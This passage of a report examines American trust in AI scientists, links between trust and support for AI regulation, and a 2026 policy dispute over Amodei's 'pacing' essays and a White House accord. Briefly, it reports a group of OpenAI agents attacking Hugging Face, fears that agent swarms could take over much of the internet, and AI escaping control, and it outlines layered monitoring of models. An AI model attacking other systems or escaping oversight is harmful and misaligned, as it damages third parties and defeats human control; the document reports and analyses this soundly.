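| Unbiased | Give the public unbiased conclusions | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 | 3.31 |
| | Overcome human and political biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 | 3.08 |
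| Self-correcting | Catch mistakes through peer review | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 | 3.22 |
| | Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 | 2.90 |
| | Act to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 | 3.19 |
| Beneficial | Have benefited the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| | Have benefited people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 | 3.29 |

The three "prudent" items are easy to misread because they are worded as criticisms. One is whether science by AI scientists "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". In 2024, 59% agreed and 9% disagreed, which would give an average of about 3.6 if strong agreement counted as 5. Walter and colleagues report 2.26, so they must have reversed the scale, and a low score means that people expect unintended consequences. Their paper also shortens one item to "biased in area", but the question was whether scientists give unbiased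 conclusions, so a high score is good there too.

### Where AI scientists score lower

AI scientists score lower than scientists in general on all 13 items, by an average of 0.33 points. The gap in competence is 0.26 points, while the gaps in trustworthiness (0.59) and shared values (0.52) are about twice as large. Based on how much answers varied in 2024, the trustworthiness gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference by the usual convention.

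Americans don't seem to think AI scientists behave much worse than other scientists in their everyday work. The two groups get nearly the same scores for arrogance, cutting corners, preventing fraud and taking responsibility for mistakes. AI scientists score lower on sharing people's values, being unbiased, and the effects of their work on the world. A campaign to show that AI researchers follow good scientific practice would therefore miss most of the problem, because people might reasonably accept that a researcher's experiments are sound and still not want what she is building.

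AI scientists get their lowest score on unintended consequences, which Walter and colleagues single out as the source of the low ratings. That item also had the largest gap in 2024 (0.67), but in 2025 its gap was 0.52, no larger than the gap in shared values and slightly smaller than those in trustworthiness and personal benefit. Scientists in general also score below the middle of the scale on unintended consequences, so a good part of this suspicion applies to science as a whole.

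Many of the low scores also reflect indecision. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2024 figures, 28% agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, 27% disagreed, and 45% neither agreed nor disagreed. For scientists in general, 59% agreed, 13% disagreed, and 27% took neither side. The larger share of neutral answers for AI scientists accounts for more than half of the 31-point gap in agreement. On shared values, 51% took neither side, which is reasonable for people who have never knowingly heard an AI scientist speak.

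Answers to another question are easier to compare across professions. In February 2024, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked all 1,555 respondents how much they trusted various groups to act in the best interest of people like them.

| Group | At least a moderate amount | A lot or a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 77% | 41% |
| Police officers | 73% | 36% |
| Scientists | 72% | 36% |
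| Judges | 67% | 24% |
| Climate scientists | 65% | 39% |
| Journalists | 52% | 16% |
| Religious leaders | 50% | 17% |
| AI scientists | 46% | 12% |
| Business leaders | 37% | 5% |

On this measure, AI scientists are closer to business leaders than to other scientists. Because the question is only about benevolence, this again suggests that people's doubts are about whom AI scientists work for. The choice of cut-off also matters a lot, since one could truthfully report that either 12% or 46% of Americans trust AI scientists.

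AI scientists' overall FASS score did not differ significantly between 2024 and 2025. Walter and colleagues infer that the negative views are more than a passing panic about a new technology, though a year is a short time to judge that. The score for having benefited "people like me" rose from 3.15 to 3.34, while the score for trustworthiness barely changed (2.99 to 2.97). More people seem to be finding AI useful without coming to trust the scientists behind it.

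### Ratings by political ideology

In the United States, opinions of scientists usually depend heavily on politics, but opinions of AI scientists hardly do. The table shows how much higher liberals' average FASS score is than conservatives', and the share of the variation in respondents' scores that ideology accounts for.

| Group rated | Liberal–conservative gap | Variance explained by ideology |
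|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists, 2023 | 1.32 | 31% |
| Scientists in general, 2024 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Scientists in general, 2025 | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI scientists, 2024 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI scientists, 2025 | 0.28 | 2% |

Liberals rated climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general higher than conservatives did, but in 2025 the gap was only a third as large for AI scientists as for scientists in general. Knowing someone's ideology would barely help predict their rating of AI scientists. Walter and colleagues also recorded respondents' use of eight kinds of media, from Fox News to science programmes. In 2025, ideology and media use together accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 38% for scientists in general, but only 7% for AI scientists.

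Walter and colleagues conclude that AI science has not been politicised so far. That is probably right, but the low percentages also have a less reassuring explanation. If many people have no settled opinion of AI scientists, their answers will be partly random, and nothing, including ideology, can predict the random part. These unsettled opinions could still become partisan once politicians tell people which side to take. After all, Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 points in less than two years during the pandemic.

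Annenberg doesn't seem to have published ratings of AI scientists by ideology since February 2025, so the best later evidence concerns attitudes to AI itself. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, in which Democrats and Republicans differed little in how they rated AI's risks and benefits. Among Democrats, 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 27% considered it very or extremely beneficial, compared with 47% and 29% of Republicans.

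The 2026 findings are more mixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on surveys of about 1,300 adults in February–March and June–July.

| View | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
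| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |

The parties differ by 22 points on regulation, although most people in both think the government has done too little. The gap between the parties didn't widen between spring and summer on any of the three questions. Opposition to data centres rose sharply in both parties, slightly more among Republicans. If opinion on AI were following the pattern of climate change, we would expect the parties to move apart.

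These figures can't substitute for ratings of AI scientists, because the political gap may even be reversed. Democrats are somewhat more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's effect on the country (though the five-point difference in the summer survey could be chance), whereas liberals in 2025 thought somewhat better of AI scientists than conservatives did. Liberals may respect scientists in general but dislike what AI scientists make. The ideological gap in the ratings may also have closed or reversed since February 2025.

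### Who counts as an AI scientist?

The survey didn't ask respondents who they thought "scientists working on artificial intelligence" were. The phrase covers an engineer at OpenAI who trains the next model, a professor who uses AI to read X-rays, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn that AI could cause human extinction.

An average trustworthiness score of 2.97 could therefore mean different things. Nearly everyone may be lukewarm about every kind of AI scientist. Or half the respondents may have pictured a company engineer and given an average of 2.4, while the other half pictured an independent academic and gave about 3.5, nearly as high as the score for scientists in general. The average would be the same in both cases, but only in the second would the public take an academic's warning about AI almost as seriously as any other scientist's. Engineers could also be the more trusted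 group, if people respect those who build AI and think those who warn about it are cranks.

Association with companies may lower AI scientists' ratings. In November 2026, only 33% of American adults had confidence in technology leaders, a lower share than for any other group in the survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). People also tend to think better of publicly funded scientists than privately funded ones, and much of the best-known AI research takes place in companies. Still, nobody seems to have tested whether the word "AI" makes people think of a company.

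For *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, 2,780 American volunteers from an online panel each rated four occupations, so about 250 people rated each one. "AI scientist" was not on the list, but most AI researchers could be described as computer scientists. Computer scientists ranked 33rd of 45 for trust, scoring 5.05 out of 7. They came tenth for competence, but 42nd for morality and 44th for warmth, ahead of only economists. Across all the occupations, trust correlated more strongly with morality (0.64) than with competence (0.53).

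Annenberg found the same pattern for AI scientists, with high marks for ability and lower ones for character, but here it is much milder. Most of the 45 occupations scored between 5.0 and 5.5 for trust, and computer scientists did as well as climatologists (5.04). Annenberg's respondents trusted AI scientists far less than they trusted climate scientists. Politics probably doesn't explain why computer scientists and climatologists did equally well, because the volunteers were slightly liberal on average, which should have helped the climatologists more. It looks as though people distrust AI more than computing in general, but the two studies used different samples and questions, so this is only a reasonable guess.

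Annenberg could easily improve the wording, because it already asks each half of its panel to rate different groups. It could ask some people about "scientists at AI companies", some about "university scientists who study AI" and others about "scientists who warn that AI is dangerous".

FASS itself has a problem that better labels would not fix, and that also affected the experiment with alarming news articles about AI. It counts agreement that science creates new problems against AI scientists, though people may agree because they trust the scientists who warn of those problems. So if more people came to believe warnings like Bengio's, the average rating of AI scientists could fall while trust in the scientists who gave the warnings rose.

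## Does trust in scientists make people accept AI governance?

Low trust in AI scientists could reduce support for AI rules, because people who distrust scientists are less likely to listen to their warnings, or increase it, because distrust of the people who build AI is a reason to want rules. Nobody seems to have published a survey that relates trust in AI scientists to support for regulating AI, so we can't say which effect is larger. In the closest studies, people who trust scientists tend to trust AI somewhat more, and views on regulation depend much more on how dangerous people think AI is than on how much they trust governments or companies.

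### How trust could work either way

Suppose Anna and Ben both consider AI scientists very trustworthy. When Anna hears "AI scientists", she thinks of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and their warnings about extinction. She can't check their arguments, but she believes they know their subject and mean well. Because she trusts them, she is worried and wants the government to require safety tests before companies release new systems. If she learned that they had exaggerated the danger, she would see less need for the tests.

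Ben thinks of the engineers who train AI systems at large companies. He believes they are careful and would never release anything dangerous, so he considers compulsory tests a waste of time. If he learned that they had hidden a failed test, he would trust them less and want stricter rules.

A weak or missing correlation between trust and support for rules doesn't show that trust is unimportant, because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose each extra point of trust raises support by 0.4 points among people like Anna and lowers it by 0.4 points among people like Ben, and both groups are equally trusting on average. A survey of equal numbers of Annas and Bens would find no correlation, even though trust affects everyone in it. If 70% of people were like Ben, each extra point of trust would go with a 0.16-point fall in support (0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.16).

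The effect also depends on what scientists are saying at the time. If Hinton and Bengio announced that the danger had passed, Anna's trust in them would make her less interested in rules.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reviews studies that found a similar pattern with genetically modified food. People who trusted scientists and regulators were more willing to accept such food, while people who distrusted the food industry and trusted environmental watchdogs tended to oppose it. Trust in the watchdogs had an effect similar to that of Anna's trust in Hinton.

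### Whose trust, and which outcome

Studies of trust and AI measure trust in different groups and relate it to different outcomes. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) measured trust in university scientists, but its outcome was trust in AI. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) related trust in science to concern about AI. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) combined trust in scientists with trust in four other institutions.

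*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) did ask about regulation, but they measured trust in governments and companies.

| Study | Sample | Trust in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering and colleagues | Japan and UK, 2024 (3,235 people) | University scientists, government, other people | Trust in AI |
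| Palm and colleagues | US | Science in general | Concern about AI |
| Rice and Wu | 20 economies, 2019–20 (32,330) | Scientists, government, military, media and business leaders combined | Thinking AI good for society |
| Walter and colleagues | US, 2023–25 (about 1,500 to 1,700 per survey) | AI scientists, climate scientists, scientists in general | Federal funding of their research |
| Zhang and Dafoe | US, 2018 (2,000) | Companies, US government bodies, international bodies | Support for developing AI |
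| Bullock and colleagues | US, 2023 (1,099) | Government, AI companies, AI technology | Slowing AI or banning advanced AI |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 7 countries, 2025 (14,239) | Government, technology companies | Support for regulating AI |

### Trusting scientists and trusting AI

People who trust university scientists also tend to trust AI. Pickering and colleagues measured both on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people of similar age, education, politics and finances who were equally trusting of government and of other people, each extra point of trust in scientists went with 0.29 more points of trust in AI in Japan and 0.14 in Britain. Also accounting for people's hopes and fears about AI and their confidence in using it reduced these figures to 0.25 and 0.10. By that estimate, people at opposite ends of the scale for trust in scientists would differ in their trust in AI by about 1.5 points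 in Japan and 0.6 in Britain.

Ben's kind of trust would explain this, since people who respect scientists may assume that what scientists make is safe. But people in a country can trust its scientists and still be wary of AI. The British trusted university scientists more than the Japanese did (4.76 against 4.19), yet they trusted AI much less (2.48 against 3.41).

Rice and Wu found a similar pattern across 20 economies, using surveys from before the release of ChatGPT. Each extra point on their four-point trust scale was associated with 1.66 times the odds of thinking AI is good for society. In the whole sample, 65% of people thought so, and an increase of that size would bring the share to about 76%. The relationship was clear in 17 of the 20, although it was much stronger in Japan (an odds ratio of 2.81) than in India (1.18, which could be due to chance).

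Their figures don't show how much of this comes from trust in scientists. The scale counts confidence in military leaders and confidence in scientists as the same thing, and Rice and Wu report that trust in business leaders had the strongest influence on opinions of AI, while trust in the military had none. A separate question gives a better indication. It asked whether science has mostly harmed society, done equal good and harm, or mostly helped. Each step towards "mostly helped" multiplied the odds of a favourable view of AI by 1.72.

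Palm and colleagues list general trust in science among the key variables associated with Americans' concern about AI. Others include experience with chatbots and support for the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold a technology back until there is good evidence it is safe. Trust in science could raise or lower concern.

Not every study found a link between trust and support for AI. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers ranked first, with 50% of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them, followed by the US military with 49%. The analysis covered trust in companies, US government bodies and international bodies, and none of these predicted support for developing AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, the coefficients were −0.02 for companies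 and −0.01 for each of the other two, all with a standard error of 0.03.

This result differs from the research on genetically modified food, but it is weak evidence about trust in scientists. Zhang and Dafoe included university researchers in their baseline category, so there is no separate coefficient for trust in them. They also hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and few people in 2018 had knowingly used anything like today's AI. People who support developing AI may also want strict safety tests, so their support doesn't show that they oppose rules.

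### Funding research is a different question

Only one of these studies, by Walter and colleagues, asked specifically about AI scientists. It tested how well people's FASS ratings of scientists and their political ideology predicted their support for federal funding of the research. For AI in 2025, the two together explained 19.9% of the variation in support, compared with 45.9% for science in general and 60.9% for climate science.

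The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.31 means that people one standard deviation higher on that rating are 0.31 standard deviations higher in support for funding, if the other ratings and ideology are equal. Figures in brackets could easily be zero.

| Predictor | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
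| Credible | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Prudent | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Self-correcting | (−0.01) | (0.01) | 0.13 |
| Unbiased | (−0.03) | (0.08) | (0.06) |
| Liberal ideology | (0.01) | 0.25 | 0.18 |

For climate science, how credible people find the scientists is the best predictor of support for funding. For AI, credibility matters about half as much as whether people think the research has benefited them and the country. Americans seem to judge AI research more by what they get for the money. Ideology made no detectable difference to support for funding AI research, although liberals were clearly more supportive than conservatives of funding science in general.

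About 80% of the variation in support for funding AI remains unexplained. The ratings explained less of it than in 2024, when they and ideology together explained 30.6%. Some people may like AI scientists but think that companies rich enough to build AI can pay for the research themselves.

Even a strong link between trust in scientists and support for funding AI research wouldn't show that trust makes people accept regulation. Regulation limits what some scientists may do, whereas funding gives them more resources. An enthusiast who wants generous grants and no rules would count as a supporter of AI research, and so would a worried person who wants strict rules and generous grants for safety research.

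In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) give evidence that people's views of AI's benefits are fairly separate from their views of its regulation. In their 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults, people who expected AI to benefit them or society were more supportive of its use, but expected benefits did not drive support for governance.

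The team also surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished a course in AI, most of whom already worked in computing. On a five-point scale, the students supported the use of AI by 1.17 points more than the public did, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on whether the government should regulate it. The students also supported "careful management" slightly more than the public did, by 0.28 points. So the belief that AI research is beneficial, which is the better predictor of support for funding, may barely help predict support for regulation.

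### Trust in governments and companies

Trust in companies and in AI itself does go with less support for tough restrictions. In 2023, Bullock and colleagues asked Americans about slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation, and about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and the development of sentient AI. These are the standardised coefficients before and after controlling for how risky people thought AI was.

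| | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI | Slowing AI, with risk included | Banning advanced AI, with risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | (0.05) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk is by far the best predictor of support for restrictions. Adding it to the model also weakens the coefficients for trust, which makes sense if trusting AI companies reduces support for restrictions partly by making AI seem safer. A similar study of trust in scientists should report results with and without perceived risk. If trust in scientists increases support for rules by making people think AI is dangerous, comparing people who see equal danger would hide most of that effect.

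Bullock and colleagues' conclusion that people who trust government more favour regulation holds only when comparing people with equal trust in companies and AI technology. In the whole sample, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of bans (−0.20).

The sign changes because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies and the technology. When Bullock and colleagues used a single question about trust in governments, the coefficients predicting support for slowing AI were 0.09 for trust in governments, −0.21 for trust in companies and −0.38 for trust in the technology. Someone whose trust in governments is one standard deviation above average typically trusts companies 0.68 standard deviations more than average and the technology 0.62 more. Adding the three effects gives 0.09 − 0.21 × 0.68 − 0.38 × 0.62, or about −0.29,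 which is almost exactly the correlation in the whole sample.

The coefficient for government is also much smaller here than the 0.23 in the table, which comes from an index that includes two extra questions about whether governments have the *power* to regulate AI. People who think regulation would work have a reason to support it, whether or not they trust the politicians in charge.

We can also use trust in AI to estimate how much Ben's route might matter. One standard deviation more trust in university scientists was associated with about 0.29 standard deviations more trust in AI in Japan and about 0.15 in Britain. If trust in AI reduced support for slowing it as much as in the American survey (−0.37), the effect of trusting scientists through this route would be about −0.11 in Japan and −0.06 in Britain. Both effects are small, and a rise of only about 0.2 standard deviations in perceived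 risk would cancel the one in Japan. This estimate is rough because it combines different countries and questions and assumes that the correlations are causal, but it suggests that Anna's route wouldn't need to be very strong to outweigh Ben's.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked a milder question in December 2025. People in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. The gap between people with high and low trust in government was only 0.12 points, and the gap for trust in technology companies was 0.13 points. With standard errors of about 0.08, neither gap is clearly different from zero.

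The surveys' findings on trust in companies are easy to reconcile, because someone who trusts a company can agree that it needs some rules but still object to banning its most important product. People who trusted companies more also tended to see less risk, both in the seven-country survey (a correlation of −0.37) and in the American one. The effect of trust therefore probably depends on how strict the proposed rule is, and a question about "regulation" in general may miss it.

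### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

Many people want rules for AI but have little confidence in the people who would make them. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 82% of Americans thought that AI or robots should be carefully managed, but only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI. If both figures are accurate, at least 56% of Americans wanted careful management but lacked that confidence in the government. More people (41%) were confident in technology companies in general, though fewer were confident in each big company the survey named.

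People outside the United States are often more confident than Americans in their government's ability to regulate AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Americans were divided, with 44% trusting their country to do so and 47% not. Across the countries surveyed, medians of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China. People who distrust their own government to regulate AI may therefore still want rules, and some Europeans may prefer that the EU set them.

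People can rationally want rules from a government they distrust, because the alternative may be worse. A diner who thinks the food inspector is lazy may still prefer lazy inspection to none, especially if he trusts the restaurant even less. Zhang and Dafoe cite a study in which people with little trust in others wanted more government regulation even when they thought the government was corrupt. A later study they cite found that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust major companies. This suggests that the difference between the two kinds of trust matters more than the level of either.

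People may also care more about the purpose of a rule than about who writes it. Lundgren and Tallberg tested this by showing each respondent nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from government authorities or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers chose these features at random so they could measure how much each affected people's choices.

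People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Having government authorities write it instead of companies added only 2.9 points, as did making it international. Even the less popular options were rated above the middle of the scale on average.

People's preferences for who wrote a proposal varied by country and by how the AI would be used. Chinese respondents were about 10 points more likely to choose a proposal if it came from government, and Americans were 3 points more likely, while Brazilians slightly preferred proposals from companies. For AI at work, people had no clear preference, perhaps because they are used to employers setting the rules there.

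However, respondents were only choosing between one-line descriptions. People may care much more about who wrote a rule when it comes from a real government with a leader they can name. None of the proposals came from scientists, either. Adding "independent scientists" as a third possible author would be an easy way to test whether their involvement makes a rule more acceptable, and whether it does so only for people who trust them.

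### Cause and effect

Even a survey that asked about both trust in AI scientists and support for rules couldn't easily show that one causes the other, because something else may affect both. Education is unlikely to matter much, since it had almost no relationship with trust in scientists across 68 countries, or with support for slowdowns or bans in Bullock and colleagues' survey.

In the United States, party affiliation is a more serious problem. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to be confident in scientists (90% against 65% in Pew's October 2025 survey) and to say that the government has done too little to regulate AI (80% against 58% in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey). Suppose 1,000 people from each party match these figures, and trust in scientists has no effect on their views of regulation. Among the 1,550 people who trust scientists, 71% would still say the government has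 done too little, compared with 63% of the 450 who don't. An analyst who ignored party could mistake this eight-point gap for an effect of trust.

Researchers can avoid this error by comparing people within the same party, or by asking about AI scientists specifically. Ideology hardly predicts ratings of AI scientists, so it can't create much of a false link between those ratings and support for rules.

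The influence of politics may also differ between countries. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of a German survey from 2023, found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought current policy was adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship with left–right views across their seven countries. More specific values may matter too. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that attitudes to AI depended on individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and general scepticism about technology. Someone who thinks new technology is mostly about profit may both distrust the scientists who develop it and want to regulate it, without either opinion causing the other.

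The influence could also run from views about AI to trust in scientists. Someone who already wants strict rules may come to admire Bengio because he agrees with her, and someone who enjoys using AI may start to think well of its makers. Statistical models alone don't show which way the influence runs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that a model in which values and perceived benefits affect support for AI fitted their data adequately, but they point out that models with different causal assumptions can fit the same data equally well.

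Surveying the same people repeatedly would give better evidence than a single survey. Researchers could check whether people who trusted AI scientists more in one year became more supportive of regulation by the next, though some event in between could still have changed both. Annenberg has asked its panel about AI scientists in some years and about regulation in others, so it may already have the answers needed for a version of this comparison.

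An experiment would provide even better evidence, but no published one seems to have changed people's trust in AI scientists and then measured their support for AI rules. Experiments with alarming articles about AI don't test this, because they change what people hear about the danger, not their trust in the source.

Researchers can give randomly chosen participants a reason to trust someone, although they can't assign the trust itself. It is hard to find a reason that carries no information about AI. Telling people that a researcher gave up a fortune to criticise his employer, for example, might increase their trust in him, but it would also suggest that the company has something to hide. A record of accurate predictions in another field would be a better choice.

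Half of the participants could read about this record and the other half a neutral biography. Everyone would then read either a warning from the researcher or his assurance that his company's systems are safe, and say whether they support compulsory safety tests. If Anna and Ben are realistic, reading about the good record should increase support for the tests when the researcher gives a warning and reduce it when he gives an assurance.

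## How do politicians, companies and advisory panels use the disagreement?

Most politicians are no better able than the public to check the technical arguments about AI risk, so they rely on experts. Since the experts disagree, politicians can nearly always find some who support what they already want to do. Companies can do the same, and they employ many of the experts. Advisory panels are meant to help by summarising the whole field, but they have to find a way to describe such wide disagreement.

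### Four uses of disagreement

Politicians choose which experts testify, so they can hear only from ones who agree with each other. In July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony on how to regulate AI from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three witnesses had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction two months earlier. In September, the Senate Intelligence Committee also heard three witnesses, and the only AI researcher among them was Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover are ridiculous. The hearings covered different subjects, so the senators may have had good reasons for both choices. But anyone who watched only one hearing would have been badly misled about what AI researchers think.

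Politicians can also treat dissent as a reason to wait. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that rules should rest on better evidence about what AI systems can do, and asked Li and other academics to help supply it. He also objected that the bill regulated models by size rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

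Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, treated the same uncertainty as a reason for precaution. In an October 2023 speech, he said that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, but that the consequences of losing control would be so serious that governments should prepare anyway. The following week he hosted the summit that commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*.

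The fourth use is to dismiss a warning as self-interested. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations written in its favour.

Newsom and Sunak drew nearly opposite conclusions from the disagreement among experts, which alone supports neither conclusion. Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive soon and little can go wrong in the meantime, while precaution makes sense if the harm would be permanent and the precaution imposes little burden. Requiring companies to report incidents burdens them much less than banning new models, so the same uncertainty could justify a reporting requirement but not a ban.

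### The American dispute of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

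Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreements with countries such as China. He did not want companies to stop training new models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said they agreed with him.

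Trump dismissed the warning within hours, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He said that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, and that America was ahead of China and should stay there. The first claim is a forecast that many AI researchers would reject, and Trump gave no evidence for it. The second could justify moving fast even if the danger is real, but it is much stronger for risks such as job losses than for loss of control, because an AI system that escapes control would harm the winner of the race as well.

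On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
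- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the models, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that it names no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Amodei's main request was a limit on how fast companies may improve their models, and none of the four layers includes one. The lack of such a limit probably explains how he and Trump could both sign.

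The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the poll combined the two, it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of the dangers of AI and how many were thinking of their electricity bills. Later that month, House members from both parties launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

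In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for binding laws. Companies would have to assess the risks before training or using a new frontier model, let government agencies or licensed testers examine it, and accept embedded evaluators. Regulators could block models they considered too dangerous. Nobody could use a much more capable model to develop the next one until 60 to 90 days had passed, except for safety work.

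Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does thought his plan did too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, responded that merely slowing down was not enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Amodei's claim that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues for. The rest of the plan depends on that claim, so if thezvi is right, a 90-day wait only delays the catastrophe.

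### The charge of self-interest

Critics from different backgrounds accuse AI companies of warning about danger to win favourable rules. Andrew Ng made this charge in 2023 and Sacks in 2025. Hot Air's conservative commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei's rules would put AI development under the control of auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says that big companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

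*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he concludes that companies in that position should not decide how fast everyone develops AI. This argument is more persuasive than the claim that the warnings are a trick, because it doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

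Some evidence points to a commercial motive. Anthropic sold its shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so its owners have much to gain from rules that favor it. Amodei also says that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. That may be true, but it also suits a company that was catching up then and is ahead now. When his second essay came out, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much, but they may have thought that Congress would never pass it, and one morning's share price is poor evidence.

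Regulation can favour large companies. If complying with a law cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but only 0.02% for one with $50 billion.

Amodei replies that his rules would cover only the companies that build the most advanced models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws, and leave AI companies liable when people sue them for harm. This answers much, but not all, of Le Pogam's objection. A startup that makes videos with AI would have no new duties, but one that grew large enough to compete with Anthropic would face them just as it became a threat.

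The waiting period could even hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. If it applied only to models better than any that already exist, the leading company would have to wait up to 90 days after each advance, while a competitor still catching up would not. Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose most of its lead. If regulators instead applied the wait to every large new model, the leader would keep its advantage. Whether the proposal is self-serving therefore depends partly on how a bill defines "more capable".

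A law could also address Hot Air's complaint about auditors. Amodei suggests METR as a possible embedded evaluator. Congress could require evaluators to disclose who funds them and bar those with ties to the companies they inspect. That would protect the public whether or not Amodei had an ulterior motive.

### Support for rules and lobbying against them

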